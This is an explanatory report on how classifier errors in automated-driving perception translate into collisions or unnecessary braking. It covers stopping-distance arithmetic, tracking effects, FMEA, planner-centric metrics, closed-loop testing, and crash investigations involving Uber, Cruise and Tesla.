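If the classifier labels a shadow as a pedestrian, the car may brake hard unnecessarily, which mainly endangers the people behind it. When two cars brake equally hard, the one behind needs a gap at least as long as the distance it covers before its driver reacts. At 50 km/h with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that is 21 metres. In a simulation shown in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), a car stopped for a falsely detected object even though only one corner of it was in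 the car's lane.

The direction of the confusion matters too. Mori, Brown and Peters (2023), in *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving*, point out that mistaking a child for a dog may be worse than the reverse. They derived a set of classes from German traffic law by separating two kinds of object whenever the law requires a driver to treat them differently. For example, a driver may have to give way to a person but not to a wild animal. They concluded that most confusions between the resulting 39 legal categories would directly make the car break a rule, and found only two cases in which one category could serve as a cautious substitute for another.

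However, breaking a rule does not necessarily hurt anyone. By design, the method also excludes speed, which strongly affects how badly a collision injures people.

### How long the error lasts

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, needs half a second to respond to what its camera records, and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. It covers 6.9 metres before it starts braking and 13.8 metres while braking, so it stops after 20.7 metres. If a person is standing 20.7 metres ahead and the classifier labels them correctly, the car stops just in time. If the classifier mislabels them as a pole for the first half second, the car covers another 6.9 metres before braking and hits them at about 35 km/h.

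For a person standing exactly at the stopping distance, the collision speed is

v_hit = √(2 × a × v × t)

where *a* is the braking, *v* is the car's initial speed and *t* is how long the error delays the braking. The formula applies until the collision speed reaches *v*, which in this example takes one second. The first moments of delay matter most. A delay of a tenth of a second, or one frame at ten frames a second, already leads to a collision at 16 km/h.

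The same error may do no harm at a greater distance. The table shows what happens if the person is standing 30 metres ahead and the car has no room to steer around them.

| Initial speed | Stopping distance | Correct label from the start | Wrong label for 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | Stops in time | Hits them at 34 km/h |
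| 70 km/h | 36.7 m | Hits them at 35 km/h | Hits them at 55 km/h |

At 60 km/h the error causes the collision, and at 70 km/h it makes an unavoidable collision much worse.

Rain can increase the danger by making classification errors more likely and, as Wörmann and colleagues note, by lengthening the braking distance. If a wet road limits deceleration to 4 metres per second squared, the car travelling at 50 km/h hits the person at about 10 km/h even with the correct label. If the label is wrong for the first half second, the car hits them at 29 km/h.

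An error is most dangerous when the car never corrects it. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives special attention to complete failures of perception, such as missing an object, because the car may not respond and may collide at full speed.

### How tracking and prediction change the error

The tracker can correct a brief classification error. Suppose it gives each object the label that was most common in the last five frames. If the classifier labelled someone "pedestrian" in the first four and "pole" in the fifth, the tracker still labels them "pedestrian".

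But the same rule can prolong an error. If the last five labels were all "pole", the tracker needs three correctly classified frames to change the label, whereas a tracker that used only the newest label would need one. At ten frames a second, the difference is 0.2 seconds, enough for a car that would have stopped just in time to collide at 22 km/h instead.

A single wrong label can also interrupt the track if the tracker uses labels to match detections, as Autoware's does. If a pedestrian is labelled a pole for one frame, such a tracker may treat the pole as a new object with no history and have to estimate its velocity again. If each measured position can be wrong by 0.1 metres, a velocity calculated from two frames 0.1 seconds apart can be wrong by 2 metres a second, which is more than walking speed. After half a second, the possible error falls to 0.4 metres a second. The tracker may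 therefore need several frames to recover from a one-frame mistake. Repeated changes of label erased a pedestrian's tracking history in this way before an Uber test car killed her in 2018.

A wrong class can lead to a wrong prediction even when the position and velocity are right. For example, a person 2 metres from the car's lane might be walking towards it at 1.5 metres a second. If the person is labelled "pedestrian", the prediction module can predict that they will be in the lane in 1.3 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 19 metres. If the label is "cyclist", the module might predict that they will turn and ride along the road. If the label is "pole", it may discard the measured movement as noise.

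### Listing dangerous errors in advance

Engineers can look for dangerous confusions before the car drives by using failure mode and effects analysis, an established method. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes its four stages. Engineers list the ways a component can fail, identify the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by combining probability with severity, and act against the riskiest ones.

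Salay and co-authors adapted the method to classifiers in 2019. In their version, which Ferreira and colleagues recommend as a starting point for designing better monitors, engineers work out how the car would act after each kind of classification error and how severe the result would be. A row for a pedestrian labelled as a pole might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Error | Pedestrian classified as a pole |
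| Possible cause | Person in dark clothes beside a lamp post at dusk |
| Situation | Person in the lane 20.7 m ahead, car travelling at 50 km/h |
| Effect on the car | Planner expects no movement into the lane and brakes 0.5 s late |
| Result | Collision at about 35 km/h |
| Severity | High, with serious or fatal injury possible |
| Probability | Chance of this situation × chance of this error in it |
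| Action | Collect more images at dusk, and slow down for any upright object close to the lane |

The reverse error, a pole classified as a pedestrian, needs its own row, with unnecessary braking as the effect. A classifier with *n* classes has n(n − 1) pairs of true class and wrong prediction, which is 56 for eight classes and 506 for the 23 classes of nuScenes. Each pair can need several rows for different speeds and distances. In practice engineers have to group similar errors, and may overlook a dangerous combination when they do.

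The probability is hard to fill in because it changes with the conditions. *The missing link* (2021) splits the dangerous situations by conditions that affect perception, such as light or weather, and adds up the results:

P(error) = Σ P(error in condition j) × P(condition j)

For example, suppose 5% of the dangerous situations occur at dusk and the classifier makes this error in 4% of them, compared with 0.2% at other times. The overall probability of the error in a dangerous situation is 0.05 × 0.04 + 0.95 × 0.002 = 0.39%. About half of the errors occur at dusk, so extra training images taken at dusk are probably worth collecting.

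The analysis also depends on which components engineers include. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual practice of leaving out components not rated as safety-relevant, because those that use AI can still contribute to hazards. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), from the self-driving truck developer Torc, applies failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to machine learning more generally.

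### Searching for the speeds and distances at which errors matter

A table of failures relies on people to think of the dangerous situations. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, developed a way to search for them by computer. They started with a safety rule, such as "the distance to the obstacle always stays above zero", and then followed these steps:

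1. Simulate the car with an imaginary classifier that is always right, and find the starting speeds and distances at which the car obeys the rule.
2. Repeat this with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. Keep the starting points that are safe in the first case and unsafe in the second. Only here can the classifier make the difference between safety and a collision.
4. Search for images from this region that the real classifier gets wrong.
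5. Simulate the whole system with those errors and check whether it breaks the rule.

The third step saves a lot of work by removing situations where the car is safe whatever the classifier outputs, and those where even a perfect classifier could not prevent a collision.

Dreossi and colleagues tested an emergency braking system approaching a stationary car. Its radar had a range of 30 metres, and the system relied on a camera and the classifier AlexNet for anything farther away. They varied the obstacle's distance, its sideways position and the brightness of the image. Here are six starting points with a classification error:

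| Initial speed | Initial distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | Collision |
| 27 mph | 45 m | Collision |
| 31 mph | 56 m | Collision |
| 24 mph | 35 m | No collision |
| 25 mph | 45 m | No collision |
| 28 mph | 50 m | No collision |

In two of the collision cases, the researchers moved the obstacle sideways so that AlexNet recognised it, and the car then avoided it from the same speed and distance. This is good evidence that the classification error caused those collisions. Another classifier, Inception-v3, made a mistake at 4.9 metres, but it had no effect because the system relied on radar at that range.

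The exact speeds and distances probably don't apply to other cars. A car that braked at 7 metres per second squared within half a second of the radar detecting the obstacle would stop from 25 mph in about 15 metres, half the radar's range. The collisions therefore seem to depend on this system's rules for accelerating, warning the driver and braking, so engineers would have to repeat the search for their own car.

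In a second test, a simulated car had to brake for cows, using a network that was 95% accurate on its validation images. Most of the misclassified images the search found led to a collision. The method can show that a system is unsafe, but finding no collision doesn't prove that it is safe. The search also misses errors caused by anything the researchers don't vary, such as the shape of an unfamiliar vehicle.

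### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

Ordinary accuracy weights every wrong label equally. Mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, also does not account for how far away an object is or which way it is facing, as Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020) note in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*. Missing a parked car 60 metres away therefore lowers the score as much as missing one pulling out just ahead.

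Philion and co-authors proposed an alternative in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). They trained a neural planner that outputs probabilities for where the car will be at each future moment. They run it once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the two plans differ. The score, called planning KL-divergence or PKL, is

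PKL = Σ_Δ D[P(position after Δ | true objects), P(position after Δ | detected objects)]

In *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), the sum covers moments up to 4 seconds ahead. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is Σ p_i ln(p_i / q_i). This is zero when the distributions are the same, so a perfect detector scores 0.

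The calculation is easiest to follow for a planner that can only stop or drive on. The table shows example probabilities that the planner stops for each of four classification errors.

| Error | With true objects | With detected objects | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree labelled as a lamp post | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian labelled as a cyclist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Pedestrian labelled as a pole | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.76 |
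| Shadow labelled as a pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.76 |

Accuracy counts the four errors in this example equally, while the planning KL-divergence (PKL) separates the harmless one from the serious ones. However, PKL gives the same score to driving at a person and to stopping for a shadow. It measures how much the plan changes, so engineers still need a separate measure of the harm the change could cause.

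Guo, Philion and colleagues applied PKL to every entry in the nuScenes detection challenge. PKL scores were somewhat correlated with mean average precision, but the two metrics responded differently to dense traffic, the car's speed, curves and intersections. Choosing a detector by mean average precision would therefore often be reasonable, but a developer could miss a weakness in the situations where planning is hardest.

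The PKL score also depends on the planner. If the planner doesn't react to a pedestrian at the kerb, PKL may rate missing that pedestrian as harmless. *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving* (2022) criticises measures of this kind for assuming some randomness in the planner or the data. If a planner always produces exactly one path, any difference between the two paths being compared makes the divergence infinite, unless engineers spread each path into a range of likely positions.

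Averages can hide rare errors here too. *Object criticality for safer navigation* explains that researchers report the mean and median PKL over a whole dataset. If a detector's errors leave the plan unchanged in more than half of the scenes, the median is zero, no matter how dangerous the errors in the other scenes are.

### Why tests on stored images miss failures

An end-to-end network may have no labels to check, so the equivalent of a wrong label is a wrong steering angle or path, such as one that passes too close to a person at the kerb. Engineers can compare the output with what a human driver did, but a difference isn't always an error because there are often several safe ways to drive.

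Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, examined how well offline tests predict actual driving. They tested three networks that steer a car from camera images, each in 90 simulated scenarios. In the offline test, the network received a fixed sequence of images and passed if its average steering error was below 2.5 degrees. In the closed-loop test, the network steered the simulated car, so each decision affected the next image. It passed if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane's centre.

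| Network | Scenarios passed offline | Of these, failed in closed loop |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 53 | 40 |
| Chauffeur | 75 | 57 |
| Komanda | 66 | 53 |

Over three quarters of the offline passes were misleading. Only two offline failures were misleading, and in both cases the car would have drifted too far on a longer road. The offline and online tests used images from the same simulator, so image realism cannot explain the difference in results.

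Ul Haq and colleagues attribute the car's drift to small steering errors that add up. In one scenario, the steering error was below 1 degree in every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. A car heading 1 degree off course at 30 km/h moves a metre sideways in about 7 seconds. Tests on stored images never reveal this drift, because the next image always comes from a car in the correct position.

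These results are for steering networks, and classification errors may behave differently because they don't necessarily accumulate. As the car approaches a person, the person looks larger and may become easier to recognise, but the car has less room to brake. An offline test can count wrong labels, but only a closed-loop test shows whether the classifier recognises the person early enough for the car to brake.

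More recent closed-loop studies also found that perception errors don't reliably predict danger. Ma and colleagues simulated fake stop signs in 2025, and some had little or no effect on the car's driving. The misted lens that Tian and colleagues simulated the same year also had little or no effect. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues found that the harm from bit flips depended partly on their timing.

### What simulation can't settle

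Closed-loop tests are slow. A single scenario took Ul Haq and colleagues up to 20 or 30 minutes, and their study needed about 350 hours of simulation. They looked for conditions in which offline testing would be enough, but none of their rules predicted agreement between the two tests with more than 71% accuracy.

A network may also react differently to simulated images than to real ones. Ul Haq and colleagues matched 92 simulated sequences with real recordings that required similar steering. For the networks Autumn and Komanda, the average error on simulated and real images differed by less than 2.5 degrees in over 95% of cases. For Chauffeur, the difference was that small in only 66% of cases, and in all the others it did worse on the simulated images. Some of its failures in the simulator might therefore not happen on a real road.

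The real recordings showed only sunny weather, while the closed-loop scenarios also included rain, snow and fog. The comparison therefore doesn't show that simulated bad weather affects these networks as real bad weather would. The effects may differ, since Agnihotri and colleagues found that performance in synthetic fog was only weakly correlated with performance in real fog.

Simulations also contain only the situations somebody has programmed. If simulated pedestrians always cross at a steady pace, the simulation cannot show what happens when a real one hesitates, turns back or trips. Researchers also often choose difficult scenarios, so the share of simulated runs that end in a collision is not an estimate of how often a car would crash on the road.

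## What do crashes, recalls and investigations show?

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes and states a probable cause, but does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) looks for safety defects and can seek a recall. Manufacturers describe the defect and the remedy in recall filings. The resulting reports and filings do not have to identify which component failed first, so a crash can involve a misclassification that no official record lists as a cause.

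### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system and an operator in the driver's seat. The road was dry and had street lights. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the labels and predictions that the system recorded:

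| Seconds before impact | Speed | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 mph | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 mph | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 mph | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Stationary |
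| 2.5 | 44.6 mph | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 mph | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43.2 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |
| 0.2 | 40.5 mph | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her from about 107 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but it never labelled her a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross the road. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a label lasted a little longer, the system predicted her path from how that type of object normally moves. Vehicles and bicycles normally follow their lane, so it predicted that she would travel alongside the car.

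Even if the system had labeled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It gave pedestrians no expected destination unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed, but only if it kept detecting them and kept the same label. The NTSB attributes the failure to classify her as a pedestrian to a design that did not consider people crossing outside crosswalks. Darkness may have made it harder to identify her by camera, but the first label came from radar and all the later ones came from lidar.

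The changing labels used up time in which the car could have stopped. When the label became "bicycle", 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. The system could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared and increase its braking by at most 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed about 42 metres to stop.

The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake. Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called *action suppression*, to prevent false alarms from causing violent and unnecessary manoeuvres. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the system sounded an alert and planned to slow the car gently. The operator took the wheel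 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

Removing the pause alone would not have helped much. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph with the limit on how quickly braking could increase left in place. Uber later removed the pause and raised that limit fourfold. With both changes, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

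When Uber's system took control, it also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip. NTSB also named several contributing factors:

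- Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision of operators and precautions against complacency;
- the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs;
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

One finding was that Uber did not adequately manage the risk from the system's inability to classify the woman correctly and predict her path, although the separate statement of probable cause does not mention the classifier. The official explanation therefore includes wrong and unstable labels, along with problems in prediction, braking and human supervision.

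### Cruise in San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next, using two reports commissioned by Cruise, one by a law firm and one on the technical causes by the engineering consultancy Exponent.

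The robotaxi tracked the woman and correctly predicted that she would leave its lane before it arrived. It more than doubled its speed while she was still in the lane, which Koopman considers inconsistent with California's rules on approaching pedestrians. She then stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but its system did not account for that possibility. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did.

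About a second after that first collision, the robotaxi lost track of her. From then on it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently, the last time 0.3 seconds before it hit her. She had entered its lane 0.78 seconds before impact, about 6.6 metres ahead, while it was travelling at 18.4 mph. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have prevented the impact. The robotaxi sent its braking command half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

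The system had detected that something occupied the space ahead and braked in case it was a person, without relying on the label "pedestrian". This is a sensible protection against classification errors, but here the system braked too late.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's conclusion that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. This fits the finding about braking, since the car didn't need to predict where the Nissan would throw the woman in order to brake once she was in its lane. Exponent also said that the robotaxi's failure to predict that she might return to its lane contributed to the accident.

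The robotaxi stopped with the woman underneath it, then began moving again about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, and the car was pulling over. It dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera, but the system detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

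A much simpler check limited the harm. The woman's trapped legs made a wheel slip, and the system slowed the vehicle to a stop in response. Otherwise, the vehicle might have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), which covered 950 units of its driving software, traced the second movement to the collision detection subsystem. This subsystem determined whether the car should pull over or stay where it was, based partly on the location of the impact. Cruise wrote that the subsystem had "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision" and that the car would have remained stationary with the updated software.

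Mistaking a frontal collision for a side impact is a kind of classification error, but Cruise didn't attribute it to a neural network. The loss of the pedestrian label was a separate problem. Exponent also found that the robotaxi's body hid the woman from its lidar at close range, and that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. Exponent identified no hardware or software fault, so Koopman treats the crash as an example of functional insufficiencies.

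The recall covered only what the car did after the collision. NHTSA separately investigated whether Cruise's cars drove cautiously enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Did Tesla's cars detect that their cameras were impaired?

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is mainly about a runtime monitor. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the car has to warn the driver in time when glare or dust impairs the cameras.

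NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024 because of four crashes. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly, as a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) alleges more specifically that the degradation detection system fails to detect that reduced visibility has impaired FSD and to warn the driver appropriately.

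Tesla introduced this monitor when it began to remove radar in 2021. NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the alleged defect, with one death and one injury, and is analysing six more incidents that may be related. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar surroundings, and in each of them FSD either never detected a vehicle ahead in its path or lost track of it.

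An alert just before a crash is of little use. Drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to take over in the handover studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed, and a car at 65 mph travels 79 metres in that time. An attentive driver may notice the glare first, but NHTSA wrote in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they were responsible for intervening.

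The fatal crash happened in Arizona on 28 November 2023. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (2026) that a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic after an earlier accident in sun glare when a Tesla using FSD hit her at high speed. Her family has settled with Tesla on undisclosed terms. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA seven months after it happened and began developing an update to the monitor the day after filing the report.

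#### Tesla's position

Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting.

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called "direct photon-counting" eliminated the degradation caused by glare. Tesla also says it has updated its camera hardware and improved its software, according to IT之家. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the monitor's update or which cars had it.

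#### What the agency asked for

One of the 24 requests in the letter of 2 July 2026 is for all material related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to design changes in the monitor and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of relying on cameras alone. The letter does not describe the document's contents, although the title is suggestive given the dispute over camera-only driving.

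NHTSA also requested data on how well the monitor works. It asked for the number of correct alarms, false alarms, missed cases and correct non-alarms from two versions of Tesla's "Vision Failsafe", with the threshold for each. From these counts, the agency could calculate the monitor's false alarm rate and its recall (the share of real cases it catches). NHTSA also asked how much training and test data came from fog, glare and airborne dust.

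An alarm can also fail because the driver doesn't notice it. In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked Tesla why, and whether it had studied how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they needed to intervene.

The agency also listed 15 public statements and asked whether they were accurate. They include a Tesla post saying that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions" and one by Elon Musk saying that it "can operate in all conditions". A driver who believes such statements may watch the road less carefully in the conditions where the cameras work worst.

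NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD partly concerns classification. The agency defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car cannot clear and that prevent the system from "properly classifying objects or the pathway ahead". It also asked for the greatest distance at which FSD can classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. But it has not alleged that misclassification caused the nine crashes, and in some of them FSD may never have detected the object.

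#### Status in December 2026

Tesla's answers to NHTSA's information request were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the details of each crash, changes to the system and the strategy for keeping drivers attentive. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The agency does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case by early December, so the defect remains an allegation.

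### When braking is the danger

NHTSA began investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022, and the company later issued a recall. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* describes the risk as a rear-end collision with "a close-following road user". NHTSA also investigated unexpected braking by Teslas and closed that inquiry in July 2026.

The danger of such braking depends greatly on how long it lasts. Suppose a car travelling at 110 km/h brakes at 5 metres per second squared for one second, then holds its new speed of 92 km/h. A driver behind who needs 1.5 seconds to react gets about 5 metres closer before braking. This is harmless if the driver was following at a two-second distance (61 metres), but a tailgating driver may hit the car.

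If the car stops completely in a motorway lane, even a driver who was not following closely may hit it. At 110 km/h, a driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 113 metres to react and stop. If they realise only 80 metres away that the car is stationary, they hit it at about 77 km/h.

Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, reports that two fatal crashes in the United States involved Teslas that had stopped in live lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons for the stops from the public records. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* also reports that both cars had stopped on freeways before the impacts.

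The crashes show that a stop can be deadly whatever its cause, but the cause of these stops is undisclosed. A classifier might have labelled a shadow as an obstacle, but the system might also have stopped because of a fault or because the driver did not respond to warnings. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether the stops were unnecessary.

Attempts to reduce unneeded braking can create a risk that the car brakes too late or not at all, as Uber's one-second pause did in Tempe. Uber reported that removing the pause caused no increase in false alarms, but by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop. In its letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked about every update since April 2023 meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether each had changed the number of real hazards the system missed.

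### Smoke, construction zones and school buses

Several robotaxi cases in 2026 involved situations that are hard for more than one part of a driving system. Zoox issued a recall over smoke in July, and Waymo issued recalls over construction zones. On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune reported that several had entered a construction closure and that one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted. The same month, regulators began asking whether Waymo's earlier fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses had worked.

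The situations alone are not enough to count these as classifier failures. A car may enter a closed lane because it labelled the traffic cones wrongly, because it labelled every cone correctly but planned a path through a gap between them, or because it relied on a map that showed the lane as open. Smoke can hide a vehicle from the sensors, but a car can also detect the smoke and respond badly.

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. An autonomous car therefore has to recognise the bus, its flashing lights and its extended stop sign, and then apply the right rule. If a car already detects school buses but drives past them when it should stop, retraining its classifier to detect buses more reliably would not help.

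### Why the records rarely identify the classifier

Recall filings don't always give the cause of a defect. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", in the cause field of both its filings. The defect description in the 2023 recall shows which subsystem made the mistake, but not why.

Crash reports on driver assistance can be even less informative. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three further deadly crashes for which companies had reported one of Tesla's systems as engaged, but redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about them. A system reported as engaged also may not have controlled everything the car did. After a Tesla hit a house in a fatal Texas crash, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot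 In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Investigators also depend on companies for evidence. By the morning after the Cruise crash, the company's leaders knew that the car had dragged the woman. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to examine its conduct, found that employees played or tried to play the full video to officials that day but did not point out the dragging. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly and in full. The firm did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled them, though it interviewed only people on Cruise's side.

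To show that a classifier caused a crash, investigators would need the labels, tracks and planned paths from the seconds before it. They would then have to rerun the situation with only the labels corrected and see whether the car still crashed. The public record of the Tempe crash comes closest to providing this evidence, because it contains the changing labels and the predictions based on them. Uber reran that crash with newer software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. But Uber had also changed how the system predicted paths and braked in emergencies, so the rerun does not show whether correct labels alone would have prevented the crash.

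## How is the remaining risk estimated and judged acceptable?

Public records rarely show how much a classifier contributed to a crash, so engineers estimate its risk in other ways. They can measure the classifier's errors and calculate how often these would lead to harm, or count how often the whole car crashes over many miles. Developers and regulators then decide whether the risk is acceptable.

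### Adding up errors across conditions

An estimate based on the classifier uses the same weighted sum as operational accuracy, with error rates in place of accuracies. Engineers divide the conditions the car will meet into cells, as in this example with three:

| Condition | Share of objects | Error rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Rain | 9% | 1% | 0.09% |
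| Fog | 1% | 10% | 0.10% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.28% |

Suppose the car moves to a foggier region, where 5% of objects appear in fog and 86% in clear weather. The overall error rate rises to about 0.68% with the same classifier. Each percentage point that shifts from clear weather to fog adds about 0.1 percentage points to the error rate, so a developer who doesn't know how common fog is can't know the overall rate, however carefully they have tested the network.

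Software engineers call these shares the *operational profile*. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) apply the same sum to much smaller cells:

λ = Op_1 λ_1 + … + Op_m λ_m

Here Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, λ_i is the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell, and λ is the overall error rate. The method has four steps:

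1. Make the cells so small that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. This can be done with unlabelled data from operation.
3. Sample many slightly different inputs from each cell and count the wrong labels.
4. Add up the weighted error rates and calculate the uncertainty of the total.

The results can differ greatly from the error rate on an ordinary test set:

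| Data | Error rate on test set | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 8.5% | 23.4% |

The estimates for the two image classifiers are higher because small changes to an image often changed its label. The method assumes that all inputs within a cell are equally likely, but real changes, such as those in lighting, follow patterns, so the estimates are not forecasts for real use.

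The number of cells is a bigger problem. The square needed 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, and each further dimension would multiply that by 250, so nobody could test every cell for an image with thousands of pixels. Zhao and colleagues therefore compressed the images to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most common cells. For CIFAR-10 they tested 23,000 cells, which took about 43 hours at almost 7 seconds per cell.

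Many cells also contain no labelled example. In those cells, the method treats the classifier's most frequent label as correct, so if the classifier is consistently wrong there, the method counts its errors as successes. The calculated uncertainty does not include this possibility. For the points on a square, the upper confidence bound was 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%, but that precision depends on all the assumptions being right.

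### Wrong frames come in runs

The error rate per frame differs from the rate of dangerous events because one wrong frame often does no harm. Suppose a car becomes dangerous when its classifier mislabels a pedestrian in five consecutive frames. At ten frames a second, it processes 36,000 frames an hour. If 0.1% of the frames are wrong and errors are independent, the probability that five particular frames are all wrong is 0.001⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. The car would drive for about 28 billion hours, on average, before it mislabeled five frames in a row.

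But consecutive frames look alike, so whatever caused one error is likely to cause the next. Suppose the overall error rate is still 0.1%, but each error continues into the next frame with probability 0.9. The expected number of runs in an hour is then

36,000 × 0.001 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 24

This count includes overlapping runs, so seven wrong frames in a row count as three runs of five. About 2.4 separate episodes an hour last at least five frames. Both classifiers have the same accuracy per frame, but multiplying the probabilities as if errors were independent would make the second look about 650 billion times safer than it is.

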